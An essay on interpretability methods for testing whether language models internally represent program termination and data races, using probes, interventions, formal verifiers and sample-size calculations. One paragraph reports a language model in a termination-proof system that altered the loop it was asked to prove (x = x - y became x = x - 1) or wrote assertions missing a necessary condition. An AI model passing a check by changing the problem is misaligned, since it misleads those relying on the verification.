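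The probe's F1 rose as the number of layers increased from 8 to 128. Over the same range, the models' immediate answers on proofs of up to six steps became about as accurate as answers with written reasoning. Both trends are consistent with the models working out intermediate steps in their layers. But a probe for the correct answer should also score higher on a more accurate model, whatever method the model uses.

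Unlike ordinary language models, these models let each token in the problem use information from every other token, including later ones, and each token comes with a tag for its logical role. Both differences help the probe.

Vompa and Tammet do not run a causal test. They cite Sutter and colleagues' result that sufficiently flexible non-linear methods can match any network to any algorithm, even when the network can't do the task. This is a reason to restrict the method, for instance to swaps along a few linear directions. Vompa and Tammet also found signs that their models learn more than one algorithm. That problem is harder to avoid, since a swap may change one algorithm and leave another intact.

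*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) also uses labels from a solver, Z3. It studies a small transformer that learned to determine whether logical formulas with up to five variables can be made true. Each label is again a claim about all cases, but five variables have only 32 combinations of values, so a computer can check them almost instantly.

### How many passes are left

In a simple countdown, the variable itself is a ranking function, because it shrinks with every pass and can't shrink forever. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, use a less obvious loop, where `x` and `y` may start at any integers and we ignore overflow:

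```c
while (x > 0) {
    x = x - y;
    y = y + 1;
}
```

If `x` starts at 3 and `y` at −2, then `x` first grows:

| Passes completed | x | y | Passes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −2 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 | −1 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

No ranking function of the form ax + by + c works here. Each pass through the loop lowers its value by ay − b, which must be positive for every value of y. If a isn't zero, some value of y makes ay − b zero or negative. If a is zero, b must be negative, and the function eventually drops below zero as y grows, even if the loop is still running.

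Two quantities, −y and `x`, are enough to prove that the loop terminates. While `y` is at most 0, −y decreases by 1 on each pass. Once `y` is positive, `x` decreases on each pass until the loop ends.

A verifier can check such an argument. In Li and colleagues' system, a language model adds variables that store the ranking function's old and new values, and assertions that the value shrinks as required. UAutomizer then determines whether the assertions can fail. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the language model, the system proved termination for 333 of 358 programs, 22 more than PROTON 2.1. Together the two systems proved 346.

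The system also has to check that the language model has not changed the problem. In one example, the model replaced `x = x - y` with `x = x - 1`, for which `x` is a valid ranking function. In another, the assertions left out a necessary condition, so a loop that never ends could have satisfied them. *SV-LIB 1.0* (2025), a proposed exchange format for verification tasks, includes ranking functions in its witnesses and warns that a witness may contain a trivial assertion such as "true". A ranking function is therefore good evidence for a label only after a tool has checked it against the original program.

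The last column of the table is itself a ranking function. *A Primal-Dual Perspective on Program Verification Algorithms (Extended Version)* (2025) uses the fact that the number of steps remaining is a ranking function for any program that terminates. This gives researchers a numerical target to test for. The yes-or-no label is the same for this loop whatever the starting values, so a probe could predict it by recognising `y + 1`. The number of passes left depends on the starting values and falls by one with each pass. A claim that a direction tracks this number therefore predicts an order and a size, so many more results could contradict it than could contradict a claim about the label.

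For this loop, the number of passes is the smallest n for which ny + n(n − 1)/2 is at least x, if x starts above zero. Four cases show why it is a good target:

| Start | y = 1 | y = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1 pass | 1 pass |
| x = 10 | 4 passes | 1 pass |

The limit on linear probes from the odd-and-even example applies here too. If the activations encode x and y separately, a probe's scores on the two diagonals of the table must add up to the same total. The actual values add up to 1 + 1 on one diagonal and 4 + 1 on the other, so the probe can't produce them by itself. Predicting their logarithms wouldn't help.

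A countdown from n in steps of k would be a worse choice. It takes about n/k passes, and because log(n/k) = log n − log k, a linear probe could compute the logarithm of the number of passes from separate encodings of log n and log k.

Bounds also need care as labels because they aren't unique. A bound of 100 is valid for a loop that makes only six passes. *LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification* describes a system where language models propose bounds and a sound procedure confirms or refutes them. This could provide labels for larger programs, but a probe's estimate might differ from a loose bound because the estimate is closer to the true count. If the starting values are known, running the program gives the exact count.

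A countdown in the activations may also reflect the length of the model's response rather than the number of loop passes left. Merzouk (2026), in *LLMs Linearly Encode Their Remaining Output Length*, found that linear probes could predict the length of a model's whole response before it had written anything. If a model is about to trace a loop line by line, a longer loop means a longer response. Asking for a one-word answer removes this confound.

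### Locks that protect nothing

Suppose `counter` starts at 0 and two threads each execute `counter++` once. Each thread reads the value, adds 1, and writes the result back. If both threads read 0 before either writes, both write 1, and one increment is lost.

A lock prevents this, because only one thread can hold it at a time:

```c
void *first(void *arg)  { lock(&m); counter++; unlock(&m); return 0; }
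void *second(void *arg) { lock(&m); counter++; unlock(&m); return 0; }
```

If we replace `m` with another lock `n` in the second function, the program still looks protected because each thread takes a lock before it accesses the counter. But neither thread has to wait for the other, so the race is back.

Holter and colleagues state the rule that a verifier can use. If two threads access the same memory location, the sets of locks they hold during those accesses must share at least one lock. With `m` and `n`, the sets are {m} and {n}, which share none. The rule is sufficient but not necessary for race freedom, because two accesses also can't race if one always happens before the other.

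| First thread holds | Second thread holds | Timing | Race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | At the same time | Yes |
| m | m | At the same time | No |
| m | n | At the same time | Yes |
| Nothing | Nothing | The second starts after the first ends | No |

A probe that detects calls to `lock` gets the first two rows right and the last two wrong. Comparing the names of the locks is harder than detecting the calls. If each thread may hold `m` or `n`, the program is safe if both hold the same lock and unsafe otherwise. Here too, no linear probe can compute the label from separate encodings of the two names.

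Some races depend on arithmetic instead of locks. Shim, Mahmud and Jannesari (2025), in *Data Race Satisfiability on Array Elements*, describe a tool that turns the question into equations for Z3. A version of their example is:

```c
#pragma omp parallel for
for (int i = 0; i < 10; i++)
    if (i < 8) arr[i % 6 + 6 * i] = arr[2 * i];
```

The first line allows different threads to execute different values of `i`. A race needs two different values i₁ and i₂, both below 8, such that i₁ % 6 + 6i₁ = 2i₂. If i₁ is 2 and i₂ is 7, both sides equal 14, so one thread writes to position 14 while another reads it. Anyone can check this witness by hand. Changing the 8 to a 7 removes the race, because no such pair exists below 7.

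This minimal pair also tests the oracle. Shim and colleagues report that the existing tool OpenRace ignores conditions such as `if (i < 8)` to save time. It would therefore give both versions the same label, which would be wrong for one of them.

### An illustrative test

The following example uses made-up numbers to illustrate a test of the claim that a direction in an open model's activations represents whether a loop always ends.

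**Programs.** One template uses the x − 2 loop with an arbitrary unsigned integer `n`:

```c
unsigned int x = 2 * n + 1;
while (x != 0) x = x - 2;
```

Changing the 1 or the 0 gives four versions:

| Start | Loop runs while `x != 0` | Loop runs while `x != 1` |
|---|---|---|
| `2 * n + 0` | Always ends | Never ends |
| `2 * n + 1` | Never ends | Always ends |

Each version differs from its neighbours by one character. Neither digit alone predicts the label, and a linear probe can't compute the label from separate encodings of the two digits. A probe could still learn the rule "ends if the digits match", so the test needs many other templates, with different steps, helper functions and recursive calls. All programs from one template go together into either the training set or the test set. The model must also answer most of these questions correctly in one word, because otherwise a failed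 probe wouldn't be evidence about the method.

Two independent verifiers have to agree on each program's label, and a third tool has to confirm a witness. For the version that starts at `2 * n + 0` and stops at 0, the witness is the ranking function `x`. For the version that starts at `2 * n + 1` and stops at 0, the witness is that `x` stays odd. If any tool can't decide one version, the researcher drops all four to keep the labels balanced.

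*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* describes the verifier PROTON as sound when it detects that a program runs forever, but as using "high-confidence" checks, not proofs, for termination. Li and colleagues' system uses UAutomizer to check its assertions, so it and UAutomizer would not count as independent verifiers. UAutomizer and AProVE would be a better combination, although each proved termination for only about 79% of the 358 programs in Li and colleagues' comparison.

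**Baselines.** A classifier that receives only the text shows how well surface cues predict the property. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence, but a language model fine-tuned on the same text did about as well as the probe. A strong text model may also learn to analyse a program's loops, so the researcher should include a simple classifier that only counts short strings of characters.

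As with execution state, the control task is to learn an equally hard rule that the program doesn't use. Each program contains two lines that don't affect the loop, such as `p = 2 * q + 1;` and `r = (s != 0);`, with the last digit of each chosen at random. A second probe predicts whether the two digits match, and it should do much worse than the termination probe.

**Intervention.** The researcher runs the model on the version with the digits 0 and 0, which always ends, and reads the activation just before the answer. The researcher then replaces the part along the probe's direction with the corresponding part from another version. The model's predicted answer to "does it always end?" depends on what the direction carries:

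| Copied from | If it carries the verdict | If it carries the starting digit | If it carries the stopping digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start 1, stop 1 (ends) | Yes | No | No |
| Start 1, stop 0 (never ends) | No | No | Yes |
| Start 0, stop 1 (never ends) | No | Yes | No |

The first row is the most informative because both programs end, so copying a verdict should change nothing, while copying either digit should produce a loop that never ends. Swaps along random directions, scaled to change the activation by the same amount, show how often a disturbance of that size changes the answer.

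The same design works for races, with the two threads' locks in place of the two digits and "race free" in place of "always ends". Copying from the version in which both threads hold `n` into the version in which both hold `m` should leave the answer unchanged. The common-lock rule has to serve as the witness for the verdict "race free". Even leading race verifiers have wrongly confirmed programs as race free, so a person should check a sample by hand.

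### How many pairs the test needs

The simplest measure is how often the probe scores the terminating program in a minimal pair above the other one. Guessing gives 50% on average, but with 20 pairs, a probe that guesses gets 12 or more right a quarter of the time, so a score of 60% is weak evidence that the probe does better than guessing.

A standard formula gives the number of pairs needed to distinguish an accuracy of p₁ from p₀:

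n = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, counting errors in both directions, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing 60% from 50% takes (0.98 + 0.41)²/0.01, or about 194 pairs.

With 200 pairs, a probe needs at least 115 right to beat guessing by this standard. Fewer than 115 doesn't refute the claim, since a probe with a true accuracy of 60% would fall short about one time in five. But such a probe would get 108 or fewer right less than 5% of the time. The researcher can therefore fix these conclusions before running the test:

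| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 115 or more pairs right | The probe does better than guessing on new templates |
| 109 to 114 right | Undecided; more pairs needed |
| 108 or fewer right | The claim that the probe reaches 60% is refuted |
| The text classifier or the control probe does as well | The claim that the model has worked out termination lacks support |
| The swaps follow one of the digit columns | The direction carries part of the program, not the verdict |
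| The swaps change no more answers than random ones | The claim that the direction controls the answer is refuted |

The number of pairs needed rises quickly if the text classifier does better than guessing. If its accuracy is 55%, distinguishing 60% from 55% takes about 770 pairs, even if we treat the 55% as exact.

Pairs from one template also tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than independent pairs. If each template supplies m pairs and their results have a correlation of ρ, the researcher needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many pairs. With ten pairs per template and a correlation of 0.1, the required number rises from 194 to about 370, from 37 templates. Adding templates helps more than adding pairs to a few templates. At the same correlation, 20 templates provide no more information than 200 independent pairs, however many programs a generator produces from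 them.
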